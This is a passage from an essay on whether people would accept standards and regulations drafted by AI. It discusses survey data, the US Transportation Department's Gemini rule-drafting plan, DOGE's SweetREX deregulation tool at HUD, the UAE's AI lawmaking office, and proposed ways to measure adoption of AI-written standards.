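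The evidence on technical questions is also indirect. Few people want AI in politics when asked in general terms. In a 2023 survey, about 15% of Germans favoured using it for political decisions. In a 2019 European survey, 25% were at least somewhat in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The share was 43% in the Netherlands and 19% in Portugal. People rated the AI-supported choice of wind turbine sites more favourably, at about 3.1 for fairness and 3.5 for expected results. They may have been more comfortable with a technical task, or with a concrete one that an authority would check.

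Neither experiment concerned a technical standard, and no published experiment seems to have tested one. A useful study would separate the two decisions in the toaster clause. Some participants would read that an AI system had calculated the burn threshold, and others that it had also chosen which children to protect. If acceptance fell only in the second group, people would be distinguishing calculation from value judgement, as critics of full delegation do. The study should include manufacturers and regulators as well as parents, because a voluntary standard depends on all of them.

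Both experiments also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so most participants had probably never used a system that could draft a standard. More than a billion people now use AI, and familiarity could have made them more trusting or more wary.

### Twenty minutes for a draft regulation

Some governments are moving ahead with AI drafting before better surveys are available. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations, ProPublica reported the following month. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work. The sample it produced looked like a notice of a proposed rule but appeared to lack the text of the rule itself. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted to get from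 an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

The department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished in January 2026, according to an employee briefed on the matter. Staff were to check Gemini's drafts and officials would still approve them, so formally the AI would only draft rules. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people able to find errors in the drafts.

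Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking" and warned that people would get hurt. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) is more hopeful and suggests that agencies supervise a model much as they would a junior employee, with rigorous review and procedures to ensure that the review happens. The two views are compatible, since a department in a hurry may not provide that supervision.

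An agency that relies on AI must explain and justify that choice, as it already must for a mathematical model, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that explaining the choice would be difficult because nobody can generally tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

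By then the department's published plans also included AI agents that sort public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. Sorting comments this way is a poor model for standards bodies, where a single unanswered objection can matter more than how many commenters are on each side.

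### A tool that presumes deletion

The US government has gone further in using AI to help repeal rules. In 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, brought an AI tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations. SweetREX recommends keeping, deleting or partly deleting each section of a regulation. It can also draft the legal documents for the repeal and group public comments by argument.

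Staff make the final decision, but DOGE's instructions favour deletion. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of DOGE's guides and slides, calls the proposed deletions "the default case". Under these instructions, reviewers should write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, but about one sentence is enough to justify deleting a section that it would keep. Reviewers can therefore save effort by agreeing with the tool or by deleting more than it proposed.

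The tool's criteria include legal questions as well as value judgements, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its benefits to the public and whether it impedes innovation. DOGE did not specify how much a given benefit is worth, so it left at least part of that judgement to the model.

According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. One employee said the tool had made several errors, including wrongly claiming in places that a rule's wording went beyond the statute. The Daily Beast reported that a HUD spokesperson said the aim was to add to the judgement and expertise of staff, not replace them.

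James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform and Arvind Salem, a student at Stanford, argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* (2026) that an agency may not base a rule on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government can't fully know what the model learned or whether it relied on such a factor. The usual rules for buying commercial software don't let agencies demand that information. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate contracts that cover training and audits, even if this takes longer. A standards body that licensed a commercial model would need similar terms but have much less buying power than the US government.

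The public learned most of these details only after Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, requested records under freedom of information law. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported in May 2026 that it was unclear whether HUD had repealed any rule because of the tool, and that the tool was missing from the department's list of AI uses. Goodwin and Salem add that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reportedly used SweetREX to write all its deregulations.

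It is hard to tell how much of the opposition is to AI itself. Public Citizen, a consumer group that objects to both the HUD tool and the transport plan, generally defends the kind of regulation DOGE wanted to remove, so it might have objected almost as strongly if people had drawn up the list of deletions. Similarly, opponents of wind power disliked the choice of sites regardless of who made it.

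### AI-assisted lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a broader plan for a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and propose changes. The government expected lawmaking to become up to 70% faster. Like Level 5 in the German scenarios, the plan uses data about a rule's effects to revise the rule, but the country's leaders still have to enact any change.

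Those leaders are hereditary rulers whom citizens can't vote out, so obedience to the resulting laws would be weak evidence that people believe an AI system should help write them. The 70% figure is also a forecast of speed, so a government could meet it while passing laws that people resent.

### What adoption would show

Governments can punish people who ignore a regulation, so compliance with one drafted by Gemini would be weak evidence that firms would choose to follow a standard written by AI. A dislike of AI may not affect what people buy, though, because most people who buy a toaster will never learn who set its temperature limit.

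The most direct evidence would be the share of new products that follow a standard when neither law nor a large customer requires it. A standards body could test this with 40 minor clauses whose aims were already settled. It would choose 20 at random for an AI system to decide, label those clauses as AI-decided, and compare how many firms followed each group after two years. With so few clauses, the test would detect only a large difference. Firms might also follow a clause just because a dominant competitor did.

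Citation in law would show that public authorities trusted a standard enough to rely on it. Adoption by national standards bodies is also evidence of acceptance, but it is stronger evidence for ISO standards than for European ones, because ISO's members may choose whether to adopt a standard, whereas members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt European standards and withdraw conflicting national ones.

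National bodies might decline to adopt a standard written by an AI system, manufacturers might keep using the previous edition, or companies might form a consortium and write a rival. The same happens to standards written by committees, often because of patents or cost. The clearest sign of resistance to AI itself would be firms rejecting an AI system's standard and then adopting nearly the same text from a committee.

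Adoption figures mostly reflect the choices of manufacturers and regulators. If an AI system kept the toaster limit at 45 kelvin, manufacturers would probably follow it at once, since their products already comply. A parent's view that the limit is too high would not show up in these figures unless ANEC or a public authority objected on her behalf.
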